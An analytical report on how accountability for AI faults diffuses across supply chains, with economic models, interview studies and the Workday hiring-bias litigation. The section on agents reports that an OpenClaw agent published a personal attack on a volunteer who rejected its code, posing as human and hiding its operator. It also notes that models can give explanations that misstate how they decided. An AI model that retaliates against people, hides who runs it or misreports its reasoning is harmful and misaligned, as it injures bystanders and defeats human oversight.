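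Accidents also have to cost the firms something. If nobody notices that the tool rejects older applicants, that fault costs the firms nothing, so their target for preventing it is zero.

### When a safety rule makes things worse

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety never reduces total investment in safety, though a very strict one may drive firms away from the technology. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents an earlier model with a different result. In it, two companies work on a product in turn. The upstream company makes a general-purpose model and brings it to some level of safety, and the downstream company adapts it and can make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

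In the simplest case, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, the two companies split the revenue equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5 and each company earns $0.25-0.25^2$, or 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the downstream company to deliver a product with a safety of at least 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the two companies already achieve. The upstream company can stop investing, because the downstream company must then reach 0.49 by itself. The downstream company complies because it still makes a profit of about 0.005. The upstream company's profit rises to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49. A weaker minimum of 0.4 would reduce safety further, to 0.4, but any minimum below 0.375 would change nothing because the upstream company would earn more by continuing to invest.

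Laufer and colleagues also reach 0.49 in their own example, in which the companies renegotiate their revenue shares. They prove that some weak rule of this kind backfires however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share.

Rules for both companies can have the opposite effect. If the regulator requires a safety level of 0.5 from the upstream company and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both would have liked to do more from the start, but neither could rely on the other to keep an agreement. The regulation binds them both, which might explain why some firms ask for it.

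Tsoy attributes the disagreement to how the earlier model treats costs, competition and bargaining. One important difference is how the downstream firm responds when the upstream firm does less. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the downstream firm adds the same 0.25 to safety whatever it receives, unless a rule forces it to add more, so the product ends up less safe. In Tsoy's model, downstream firms make up the difference until they reach their target, so a legal minimum below that target has no effect.

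The models also differ in who pays for compliance. In Laufer and colleagues' game, the upstream company takes a fixed share of revenue, whatever its partner spends. In Tsoy's model, the supplier negotiates its fee after investing, and customers with large compliance costs pay less. If the upstream company in the numerical example received half of what remained after the downstream company's costs, then at the same safety levels as before it would earn about 0.156 by investing 0.25 and 0.125 by investing nothing, so the rule would no longer give it a reason to stop investing.

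A model company that charges every customer the same published price is closer to the first arrangement, because its price doesn't fall when one customer has to do more testing. A company that negotiates its price with a large bank is closer to the second. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures how much real firms spend on safety. They are most useful for showing what to look for in a contract, above all whether the upstream company loses anything when its customers have to do more of the safety work.

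### Reputation, repeat business and insurance

Firms divide a bill for compensation, but the same harm can damage each firm's reputation separately. If the press reports that a hiring tool rejected older applicants, the retailer and the software company may each lose customers, and their combined losses can exceed the harm to the applicants. In the example with equal shares, the retailer's incentive to test is about €6,700 too small. The test makes a loss seven percentage points less likely, so an extra €95,000 of reputational damage to the retailer would close the gap.

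A fault damages a firm's reputation only if outsiders find out about it and connect it with the firm. Shoppers recognise a retailer's name, but few could name the company that made its hiring software. Tsoy's model reflects this difference by assuming that all the reputational damage falls on the downstream firms. The damage affects the supplier indirectly, through the fees those firms are willing to pay.

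The retailer can put pressure on a supplier that the public has never heard of by threatening to take its business elsewhere. Suppose the software company expects to earn €120,000 from the retailer over the next three years. If the retailer would leave only after a harmful fault came to light, the threat is weak. Harm is rare, so the test protects only 7% of that income, or €8,400. With the software company's third of the direct loss added, the test is worth about €31,700 to the company, barely more than it costs. If the retailer instead asks to see the test results every year and leaves when there are none, skipping the test costs the software company the full €120,000.

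Insurance can remove the incentive to test or restore it. If each firm buys full cover at a fixed premium, no firm gains from the test. But if one insurer covers all three, it bears the whole expected loss of €100,000, as a single owner would. It could pay for the test and still be €40,000 better off, or make the test a condition of the policy. Three separate insurers, each covering a third of the loss, would have the same reason as the firms to leave the test to someone else.

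## What each party can see and change

Even a firm that would bear the whole loss from a faulty hiring tool can run only the tests it has the information for. In a supply chain, each firm has only part of that information and can make only some of the changes needed to fix any faults.

### How modular software divides knowledge

Programmers build large systems from modules, self-contained parts that each do one job. Each module accepts a fixed set of requests and returns answers, so other programmers can use it without knowing how it works inside. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, describe this approach as a staple of software development since the 1970s. It lets people specialise and work on one part of a system without understanding the whole.

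In the retailer's chain, the software company sends the text of a CV to the model company's servers and gets text back, but it can't inspect the model or the training data. The model company doesn't know that the retailer rejects anyone who scores below 70. The recruiter sees scores and names, but not the instructions that produced the scores.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, call the limit of what a firm can see its "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones they deal with, but little beyond that. This makes risk assessment difficult, because an assessor needs to know both how the developer built the system and what the deployer uses it for. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases nobody knows enough about both. They infer this from how providers sell their services,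 not from a count of cases.

The power to change a system is also divided. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Supply Chains* that when a model company updates its model, products built on it may behave differently. If one company owned both the model and the product, its teams could resolve the problem together, but a separate downstream firm may be unable to reverse the change without switching suppliers.

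Even information that firms pass on can lose accuracy. Suppose the retailer must tell a rejected applicant which details counted against her. Someone with access to the whole system could vary her details slightly to see how the result changes. In a chain, each firm can do this only for its own model, so the retailer has to combine its suppliers' explanations with its own. Each explanation contains small errors, and Hopkins and colleagues proved that the combined error can grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

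In simulations with small neural networks and artificial data, longer chains and more models feeding into each step made the combined explanation less like one made with full access. A person who followed the combined explanation would also have had to change more about herself to reverse the decision. Real hiring tools are very different from these small networks, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown.

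### Where engineers think their job ends

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people who build AI, including engineers, researchers and project managers at companies, universities and open-source projects. The participants consistently acknowledged that AI can cause harm, but they thought someone else should deal with it, almost always someone elsewhere in the AI supply chain.

- **Their work was too general.** One compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment and can't stop a customer from using the pipe for gun barrels.
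- **The next person would handle it.** An engineer who had built a translation demo expected anyone who reused it to know about bias, and thought the final responsibility lay with the client who put it into service.
- **Nobody had asked them to.** One participant had no time set aside for such questions, and no manager had told him to worry about them.
- **They would have too many customers.** Another knew all his current clients but doubted that he could keep track of 10,000.
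- **Questions might cost sales.** One feared that raising ethical concerns with every customer would drive business away.

The translation engineer's case is closest to diffusion of responsibility as psychologists define it, because he relied on a better-placed person to act. The participant with no time for ethics had a different problem, and reminding him of his responsibility would do little unless his employer also gave him time for it.

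Some participants did act on harms outside their own module. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a system for identifying people. Another gave low priority to a project for tracking garment workers' movements until the client withdrew. Upstream engineers can therefore make some harmful uses harder, even if they can't prevent them.

The interviews are good evidence of how engineers justify a narrow view of their job. They don't show that supply chains cause this view, because Widder and Nafus had no comparison group of engineers whose employers build and run everything themselves. Widder and Nafus also didn't measure how many faults got through.

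Widder and Nafus doubt that ethics checklists will help much, because a checklist assumes that whoever fills it in can see the whole system. Some teams passed this paperwork to contractors. Widder and Nafus favour what the anthropologist Lucy Suchman calls located accountability, in which people answer for what they can see from their own position and for their dealings with others in the chain. They want firms to see themselves as part of a "value chain", whose members add to a shared result, instead of a supply chain that passes on finished goods.

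They suggest three ways to move in this direction. In the mildest, firms keep the modules, but each can add what it learns to a model card, a short document about a model's uses and limits that would be passed along with the model. In a stronger version, customers question their suppliers and write obligations into contracts. In the most radical, developers give up modularity and build each system with the people it will affect. As an example, they cite a project whose developers met community health workers weekly for 19 months to create a patient intake form.

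The contractual version seems to suit the hiring chain best, because it could require the retailer to share its data and the software company to act on it. Building a tool from scratch with job applicants might catch more problems, but it would cost the retailer most of what it saved by buying one.

### Dependence on a few large suppliers

A customer's questions influence a supplier only if the supplier needs the customer's business. Cobbe and colleagues identify four features of algorithmic supply chains: the firms depend on one another, the chains keep changing, some providers operate across many markets and stages of production, and the chains are consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An application that uses a small company's model may still run on one of these three providers' servers, and the same provider can appear at several points in one chain.

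The software company depends more on its model supplier than the supplier depends on it, since it might have no product without the supplier, which has many other customers. Large providers usually offer non-negotiable standard contracts and reserve the right to change or withdraw their services. The retailer may be able to influence the software company by threatening to leave, but the software company probably has little such influence over its model supplier.

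*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) maps who supplied, funded, owned or worked with whom in the AI industry. The researchers started with 36 large model providers and ran Google searches about each one for every month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract these relationships from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents. They checked 50 of the relationships by hand. In 45, every detail they checked was right. One had the wrong status, and they could not check the other four.

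The table covers established ties between companies. Its last column comes from a standard index of concentration, $\sum s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is company $i$'s share of all ties. The reciprocal of the index is the number of equally connected companies that would give the same value.

| Part of the network | Companies | Ties held by the most connected 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
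| All | 3,677 | 80% | 51 |
| Chips and computing power | 740 | 86% | 18 |
| Models | 1,204 | 85% | 28 |
| Data | 559 | 71% | 38 |

Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most ties. All five were among the companies or divisions that the search started from, which makes them look more central than they would in a neutral sample. The map also counts reported relationships without weighting them by value, so a contract worth billions can count the same as a small partnership. Private deals do not appear. Cen and colleagues think measured concentration would probably be higher if they could weight companies by revenue.

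They conclude that concentration is rising, but their figures are mixed. The top tenth's share of ties has tended to grow since late 2022, despite a dip in the first year. The equivalent number of equal companies has also tended to grow, which suggests less concentration. Both can happen when many small companies join a network while the best-connected ones keep adding ties.

Concentration can help or hinder the search for faults. A supplier with thousands of customers has more reason to pay for a test that protects them all, as Tsoy's model implies, but a fault it misses can reach them all at once. The accountability horizon makes this worse, because a retailer that buys a second screening tool to check the first may not know that both run on the same model. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the two tools would share many errors.

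### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Modularity encourages firms to test each part separately, which can miss faults that arise only when the parts work together. Suppose the retailer requires applicants to pass three tools from different vendors: a CV screener, an online skills test and a program that scores recorded interviews. Every older applicant has a 75% chance of passing each tool. Half the younger applicants are certain to pass all three, and the other half have a 50% chance on each.

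A vendor that tests its tool on the full pool of applicants finds that 75% of older applicants and 75% of younger applicants pass. After $k$ tools, however, $0.75^k$ of the older applicants remain, compared with $\frac{1}{2}(1+0.5^k)$ of the younger ones.

| Tools an applicant must pass | Younger applicants who pass | Older applicants who pass | Older rate as a share of younger rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
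| 1 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 56.3% | 90% |
| 3 | 56.3% | 42.2% | 75% |

The gap arises because the same younger applicants tend to pass every tool, while each tool rejects a different set of older ones. The whole process fails the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. The vendors might not discover this by watching their tools in use. The third tool passes 90% of the younger applicants who reach it and 75% of the older ones, a ratio of 83%, so even that tool meets the rule by itself. Only the retailer can compare the people who applied with those who passed every tool.

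The two groups come from *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018), which uses them to show what happens when a person gets two chances and needs only one success. The group with uniform chances then succeeds more often, at 93.75% against 87.5%. The same tool can therefore put older applicants behind in one process and ahead in another, and its vendor may not know which process the customer runs.

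Whether such a gap is unfair depends on its cause. In Dwork and Ilvento's version, the chances reflect people's qualifications, and the two researchers treat the unequal totals partly as a technicality. The case would be different if the tools favoured half the younger applicants for having recent diplomas that the job doesn't require. Dwork and Ilvento also prove that the problem remains under the stricter standard of treating similar individuals similarly. They show that a system made of fair parts can be unfair and that some unfair parts can make a fair system, so testing a part alone can't show whether the whole system is fair.

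Training a model further can also make it less fair. Hopkins and colleagues found that a downstream developer could remove a fairness property the upstream developer had built in, though doing so set back the downstream developer's other aims. A certificate from the model company would therefore be weak evidence that the retailer's finished tool is fair.

Faults can arise between firms that have no dealings with each other. In another of Dwork and Ilvento's examples, a recruitment advertiser and a household-goods shop compete for the same advertising space. The shop bids high for new mothers, so they see fewer job adverts. If the recruiter responds by bidding more for all women, men and women may see the job adverts equally often overall while new mothers still see them less. The recruiter may be unable to detect this, because the law may forbid it to collect data on who has children.

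### Agents that choose their own suppliers

So far, people have chosen which parties and systems are in the chain. An AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision, can add to the chain itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user sets the goal, and the agent decides how to reach it and may bring in other AI systems and tools.

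A hiring agent that takes three steps, with a choice of four tools at each, can produce $4^3 = 64$ different chains of tools. The retailer might thoroughly test a chain that the agent never uses again.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, give three reasons why a user may not know about a risk. The supplier may know of the risk but keep it confidential, the supplier may not realise it has created one, or the risk may appear only when different firms' technologies interact. Agents add most to the third problem because they combine technologies in ways nobody has tried. Asking an agent to explain its decision may not help, since a language model can produce a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached the decision.

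Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, use the term "recursive diffusion" for chains in which agents start further agents, so that the chain grows faster than anyone can trace it. They drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to list 20 conditions that they think make it impossible to hold anyone to account. They found 17 of these conditions in OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

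Nguyen and colleagues' main case began when volunteers who maintain a software library rejected code that an OpenClaw agent had submitted. The agent then wrote and published a personal attack on one of the volunteers. Its accounts made it look human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The case shows how an agent can hide its operator, but a delay in identifying the operator falls short of the impossibility they describe. Their count of 17 conditions is a poor measure of severity because it gives every condition the same weight.

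The retailer could limit the problem by approving one tool for each step, which would reduce the 64 chains to one that it can test. It would lose some of the flexibility that makes an agent useful, and it would still depend on the approved tools not calling others.

### Not knowing and not looking

Some ignorance is unavoidable. The model company can't foresee every employer's cut-off, and nobody can observe how a new combination of tools treats real applicants before using it. But some ignorance is chosen, as when the retailer could compare the ages of the people it rejected and the people it interviewed, perhaps in an afternoon, but decides not to.

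A firm may prefer not to look because knowing would oblige it to act. Suppose the tool does reject older applicants unfairly, and there is a 2% chance that this comes out and costs the retailer €1,000,000. The expected loss is €20,000, which is less than the €40,000 it would cost to replace the tool. If the retailer ran the comparison and did nothing, its records would show that it knew. Suppose this would triple the expected loss to €60,000. After running the comparison, the retailer would therefore replace the tool for €40,000, so not looking saves it €20,000, even if the comparison is free.

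*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019) describes a legal rule that could discourage employers from looking for less discriminatory ways to hire. A US employer can be liable if it fails to adopt an alternative that serves its business equally well with less disparate impact (a disadvantage to a protected group, whether or not intent is proven). An employer that finds such an alternative may then have to use it. But liability also gives firms a reason to look for one. Because employers answer for their hiring decisions, vendors have an incentive to build tools that are demonstrably unbiased, and some adjust their tools to meet the four-fifths rule.

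Courts can remove the advantage of not looking by treating deliberate ignorance, which lawyers call wilful blindness, as knowledge. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes testing whether a company deliberately avoided an easy check that was almost certain to give the right answer. In its example, a firm's compliance officer could search the transaction logs for sanctions breaches in seconds. An instruction not to run the search would be evidence of wilful blindness. Under such a rule, not looking would cost the hypothetical retailer an expected €60,000, so it would do better to run the comparison and replace the tool.

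The test works less well when a check is expensive or hard to interpret, as with a full audit of a language model. Motives can also be unclear. A technical lead who made virtual-reality software for defence clients told Widder and Nafus that having managers deal with customers let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". His company may only have wanted to let engineers concentrate on their work, but the arrangement also meant they did not have to learn how clients used the software.

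One firm's choice can prevent another from finding out how a system works. According to *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), outside suppliers of algorithmic systems have refused to let independent auditors examine them, citing trade secrets. A retailer whose vendor refuses can still run its own comparison of ages, and it can make access for auditors a condition of buying. If every vendor refuses, disclosure duties could help, though they wouldn't provide results for tests the vendor hasn't run.

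## Hiring software

A US court is hearing a case very similar to the invented example of the retailer whose tool turns away older applicants. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. In February 2023 he sued Workday, a personnel software company with more than 11,500 customers, claiming that its screening tools put Black, older and disabled applicants at a disadvantage. No court has found that they do, and so far the judges have ruled mainly on whom applicants can sue over such a tool and who must hand over evidence about it.

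### A hundred rejections

Rita Lin, the federal judge in San Francisco in charge of the case, summarised Mobley's account of his job search in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024). Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools, and every one had turned him down. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection within the hour. Hewlett Packard Enterprise rejected him for a job whose requirements, he says, matched those of the contract work he was already doing there. His CV lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so a person or a program could guess his age and race.

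The plaintiffs also allege that the bias comes from Workday training its AI on information about employers' existing staff, according to Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The AI would then favour applicants who resemble those employees. Workday disputes this.

A long run of rejections is weak evidence by itself that a hiring tool is at fault. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting product in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, someone who made 100 would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers. Among a million such people, about 380 would get none, and the real number would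 be much higher because some applicants have far worse chances than others. The rejection from Unum in the middle of the night suggests that nobody read the application, but a simple rule set by the employer, such as a required certificate, could also have caused it. To show that the tool is at fault, someone has to compare outcomes for large numbers of similar older and younger applicants.

### The vendor as the employer's agent

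Federal law forbids discrimination by employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that a software vendor is neither. In July 2024 Lin agreed that Mobley had not plausibly alleged that Workday was an employment agency. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she held that employers cannot escape liability by delegating a traditional function such as hiring. Mobley had alleged that Workday's customers delegate that function when they let its tools reject applicants. If he is right, Workday is their agent and he can sue it directly.

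Lin distinguished between software that applies an employer's criteria by rote and software that takes part in the decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. A program that only enforced the invented retailer's driving-licence requirement would be the first kind, while one that scores CVs out of 100 is closer to the second. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, but let the disparate-impact claims, which need no proof of intent, go ahead.

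The ruling gives vendors more reason to look for faults. If only employers were liable, a biased tool would cost its vendor money only through unhappy customers. A vendor that counts as an agent can face claims from applicants to all its customers at once, while each employer remains liable for its own hiring. Direct claims strengthen the incentive to test, which a supplier with many customers already has in Tsoy's model.

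The ruling could also encourage vendors to have the customer confirm rejections, so that the tool never formally rejects anyone. This would improve the vendor's legal position even if the recruiter approved the results without properly reviewing them, which the ICO suspected was common among UK employers.

Workday already points to its customers' role in the decision, telling Fortune (2025) that its tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control and human oversight. It also said the tools compare applicants' qualifications with the employer's requirements and are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. That would not rule out disparate impact, because a tool can penalise long careers without identifying anyone's age.

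The law firm Seyfarth, which advises employers, doubts that most employers would describe themselves as delegating rejections to Workday. In Tripp Scott's *Workday's AI lawsuit defense puts responsibility on users*, Paul Lopez, an employment lawyer who also advises employers, expects the employer to bear the liability in the end but adds that it could argue that the software was defective. An employer may therefore tell a court that its recruiters made the decisions, and then tell its vendor that the software was to blame. These legal positions are little evidence of how carefully the employer or the vendor tested the tool.

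### One tool, thousands of employers

In May 2025, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim if they had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*). Each person has to opt in to such a collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so.

Workday had objected that it doesn't recommend anyone. Lin replied that its website advertised "job recommendations". She also described Candidate Skills Match, a Workday tool that extracts the skills from a job posting and an application and tells the employer whether the match is strong, good, fair or low. Workday had also objected that the 15,000 people had not all faced the same policy, because each customer decides whether to switch such features on and how much weight to give them. Lin held that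 they had enough in common, because all of them allegedly had to compete on unequal terms whatever each employer did with the results.

An invented example shows why both sides are partly right. Suppose the tool rates 40% of qualified younger applicants as strong and another 25% as good, while it rates 30% of equally qualified older applicants as strong and another 30% as good.

| Whom the employer interviews | Younger applicants interviewed | Older applicants interviewed | Older rate as a share of younger rate |
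| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only those rated strong | 40% | 30% | 75% |
| Those rated strong or good | 65% | 60% | 92% |
| Half of all applicants, ignoring the rating | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The tool has the same bias at all three employers, so everyone in the collective would benefit from proving it. But the harm ranges from a clear breach of the four-fifths rule to none at the third employer, which could examine its own interviews for years without finding a problem. A vendor that tests only its ratings would detect the bias but not the harm it causes.

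Lin's order was preliminary. The plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations to obtain it, and its only legal effect was to let them notify people who might want to join the case. Workday could ask Lin to reconsider once both sides had gathered evidence.

Meanwhile, Workday had mixed success in narrowing the case. In June 2026 Lin ruled that California law covers Workday's conduct at its California headquarters. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, a law firm's commentary, explains that the law applies even when applicants live and look for work in other states. The plaintiffs lost a new claim that Workday was a direct employer because they had added it without the court's permission. In July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring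 disparate-impact claims under the federal age law.

Workday asked the judge to break up the collective on 10 November 2026. On the same day it opposed the plaintiffs' September request to represent much larger classes of applicants in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes both filings. Workday argues that the case concerns three features that two companies built and trained on different data, and that each customer sets up in its own way. For the great majority of the 15,000, it says, there is no evidence that any of these features scored them.

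Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. People who join a lawsuit about rejections have mostly been rejected, so their reports would look much the same whether or not the tools were biased. The similarity between the two groups of employers is therefore little evidence that the features didn't cause the rejections. A useful comparison would need the success rates of *all* older and younger applicants at both groups of employers.

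Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, each person will have to sue alone. If each claim were worth $10,000, 15,000 claims together would put $150 million at stake, but a person suing alone might not recover the cost of a statistical expert. Workday would then face much less risk from the same fault in its tools.

### Who can measure the effect

The plaintiffs tried to get the evidence for such a comparison from Workday, but on 29 May 2026 magistrate judge Laurel Beeler denied them the two most useful sources (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*).

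Beeler held that attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential, protected Workday's bias-testing data. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, the tests were done to provide legal advice, and Workday had not sent the data to a regulator. The privilege still applied even though a public fact sheet mentioned that the company tests for bias. PYMNTS, summarising an article from the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that Workday did have to produce the historical data underlying its bias audits.

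The other source was the applicant data of Workday's customers. Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain this data on demand, so it did not control the data under the discovery rules. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) traces this to Workday's standard contract, under which customers own their content. When the plaintiffs demanded data from outside organisations, some replied that the plaintiffs should get it from Workday. Beeler encouraged the two sides to reach an agreement.

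By November the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages, and the expert also declined to give an opinion on causation. Neither side had publicly quantified the tools' effect on older applicants, more than three years into the case.

The plaintiffs' lawyers may share the blame. A week before an important deadline in January 2026, they asked for six more months, saying Workday had been slow to produce evidence. Lin said they appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel". Lawsuits can expose a fault that every firm in the chain has missed, but only if the lawyers bringing them do their work well.

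*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, by Gauri Sharma and Maryam Molamohammadi, describes what each party in hiring generally controls and what it lacks. The last column adds each party's position in the Workday case.

| Party | Controls | Lacks | In the Workday case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor | The design of the algorithm | A view of how each customer uses it | Runs tests, but has no right to customers' data on demand |
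| Employer | The choice of vendor and the settings | Access to the algorithm, and often technical skill | Holds data on its own applicants only |
| Auditor | An independent assessment | Full access to the system and its training data | The plaintiffs' expert, in a similar role, had no ages to analyse |
| Applicant | A complaint or an appeal | Details of the scoring | May not know whether the software scored her |

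Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if everyone cooperated, no single party could see enough to audit the whole system. This seems too pessimistic about detecting disparities. An employer can compare the ages of the people it rejected and the people it interviewed without seeing any code, provided it has dates of birth or can estimate ages from graduation years. Their argument is stronger about causes, because an employer that finds a gap may be unable to tell whether it comes from the vendor's algorithm, its own settings or its recruiters.

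Workday can also make this comparison for its own hiring, because it uses the same tools as its customers. Beeler ordered it to hand over the reports it had filed with federal agencies, since they might show what it knew about demographic gaps. But the main one, the EEO-1 report, counts a company's current employees by sex, race and type of job. It leaves out their ages and all rejected applicants.

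Workday tested its tools, but it and its customers have no way to combine those tests with the customers' data. Legal privilege makes it harder to develop one, because a company can lose that protection by sharing the results with outsiders, including the customers who most need them. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put bias testing under their lawyers' direction so that it stays confidential.

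Privilege does give firms less reason to avoid checking their tools for faults. In the earlier example of the retailer that preferred not to compare ages, an unexamined fault had an expected cost of €20,000. Running the comparison and then doing nothing raised this to €60,000, because the records would show that the retailer knew about the fault. If privilege kept the comparison out of court entirely, running it would not raise the expected cost above €20,000, but the retailer would also have no financial reason to spend €40,000 on replacing the tool.

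### An audit law for employers alone

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, makes employers responsible for checking certain automated hiring tools they use. They must have the tools independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tools. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Vendors have no duties under the law, and Sharma and Molamohammadi note that vendors can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

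Few employers seem to have published the required documents even after one party was made responsible, which suggests that diffusion of responsibility was not the main obstacle. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for these documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

Employers without a report did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace human discretion in hiring or substantially assist it. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools do. An employer with no report might have no such tool, might have decided that its recruiters make the real decisions, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which explanation is true. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite the 5% as the share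 of employers that posted *required* reports, a stronger claim than the study can support.

The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 suggests that some employers were breaking the law. The city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The agency also relied heavily on complaints, which are unlikely to come from applicants who don't know that a program has scored them.

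The law made employers responsible for checking their tools without ensuring that they would gain from doing so. At the maximum rate, a year without an audit would cost an employer about half a million dollars in penalties, so the law's weakness is the low chance of having to pay. An employer that publishes an unflattering audit gives rejected applicants evidence to use against it. An employer that decides its tool falls outside the law avoids both that risk and the audit fee.

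Sharma and Molamohammadi cite an analysis of 116 of the audits that employers did file, which found missing demographic data, unclear methods and unsuitable measures. Some audits covered who was on the shortlist instead of whom the tool had filtered out. If women made up 60% of the qualified applicants but 40% of the shortlist, they reached it at less than half the rate of men, even though the shortlist alone may look reasonably balanced.

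It can also be unclear what the auditor should test. One company's software may read the CVs, another's may match them to jobs, and a third's may rank them before the employer applies a cut-off. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that the law requires an audit of "the automated tool" without making clear which of these that covers. They add that job sites such as LinkedIn and Indeed may hold the applicant data an audit needs, with no obligation to share it. An annual audit can be out of date within weeks if a vendor updates its model.

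The audits required by this law test for bias by sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so the hypothetical retailer could meet every requirement and still reject the 58-year-old with a score of 67.

New York is only a rough test of giving one party all the duties, because weak enforcement might have undermined a law aimed at vendors too, and no similar city has such a law for comparison. Laws in Colorado and the EU give duties to both vendors and employers, but they are too recent to show whether that works better.

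### Letting applicants see their own scores

A newer lawsuit would give vendors a duty to applicants that doesn't depend on proving discrimination. In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, another maker of hiring software, in a California court. They allege that Eightfold gathers information about applicants from sources other than their applications and gives employers a score from 0 to 5 for how well each person fits the job. They argue that this makes its reports much like credit reports. Eightfold denies collecting data this way and says it uses only what candidates share or its customers provide.

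The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers companies that compile reports on people for lenders, landlords and employers. They must take reasonable steps to make their reports accurate, let people see their files, and investigate disputed entries. If Kistler and Bhaumik are right, Eightfold would have these duties because of what it compiles and sells, regardless of what the employer does with the score. In Mobley's case, by contrast, Workday is liable only if it acted as the employers' agent and its tools had an unlawful effect.

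The duties would let applicants check the information the software holds about them. An applicant knows her own career better than any recruiter does, and correcting a mistake could help her get the job. If the software has confused her with someone else or missed ten years of experience, she may notice at once. Eightfold would have to investigate her complaint and could then correct the entry.

She would be much less likely to discover an age bias. A score of 2 out of 5 doesn't show how younger people with similar careers scored, and every fact in her file might be correct. But if thousands of applicants obtained their scores and pooled them with their ages, they would have the kind of data that Mobley's expert lacked.

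## Lending decisions

Judges in Mobley's case are still deciding whom an applicant can sue over a vendor's tool, but US lending law largely settled that question decades ago. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 makes lenders legally responsible for their decisions to refuse loans, even when another company built the model behind them. If unclear responsibility is the main reason firms neglect checks, lenders are likely to test their models more than employers do.

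A lender must also give each refused applicant the specific reasons, so it can't rely on a score bought from a vendor without knowing what lowered it. Like the access to scores sought in the Eightfold lawsuit, these reasons can help applicants correct mistakes about themselves, but they are much less useful for finding bias against a group.

### Apple Card

In August 2019, Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card, a credit card that customers manage on their iPhones. Goldman lent the money and investigated disputed charges, while Apple designed the adverts and the screens that customers used. Within about three months, customers were complaining on social media that the card gave women lower credit limits than men.

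The New York State Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator, published its findings in *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It reviewed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through disparate impact, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). The trade news site Banking Dive reports that the regulator nevertheless criticised poor customer service and a perceived lack of transparency, which had undermined trust in the decisions. Customers had to wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms, a policy the companies changed after the investigation began. The duty to explain refusals probably helped little here, because issuing a card with a low limit is not a refusal.

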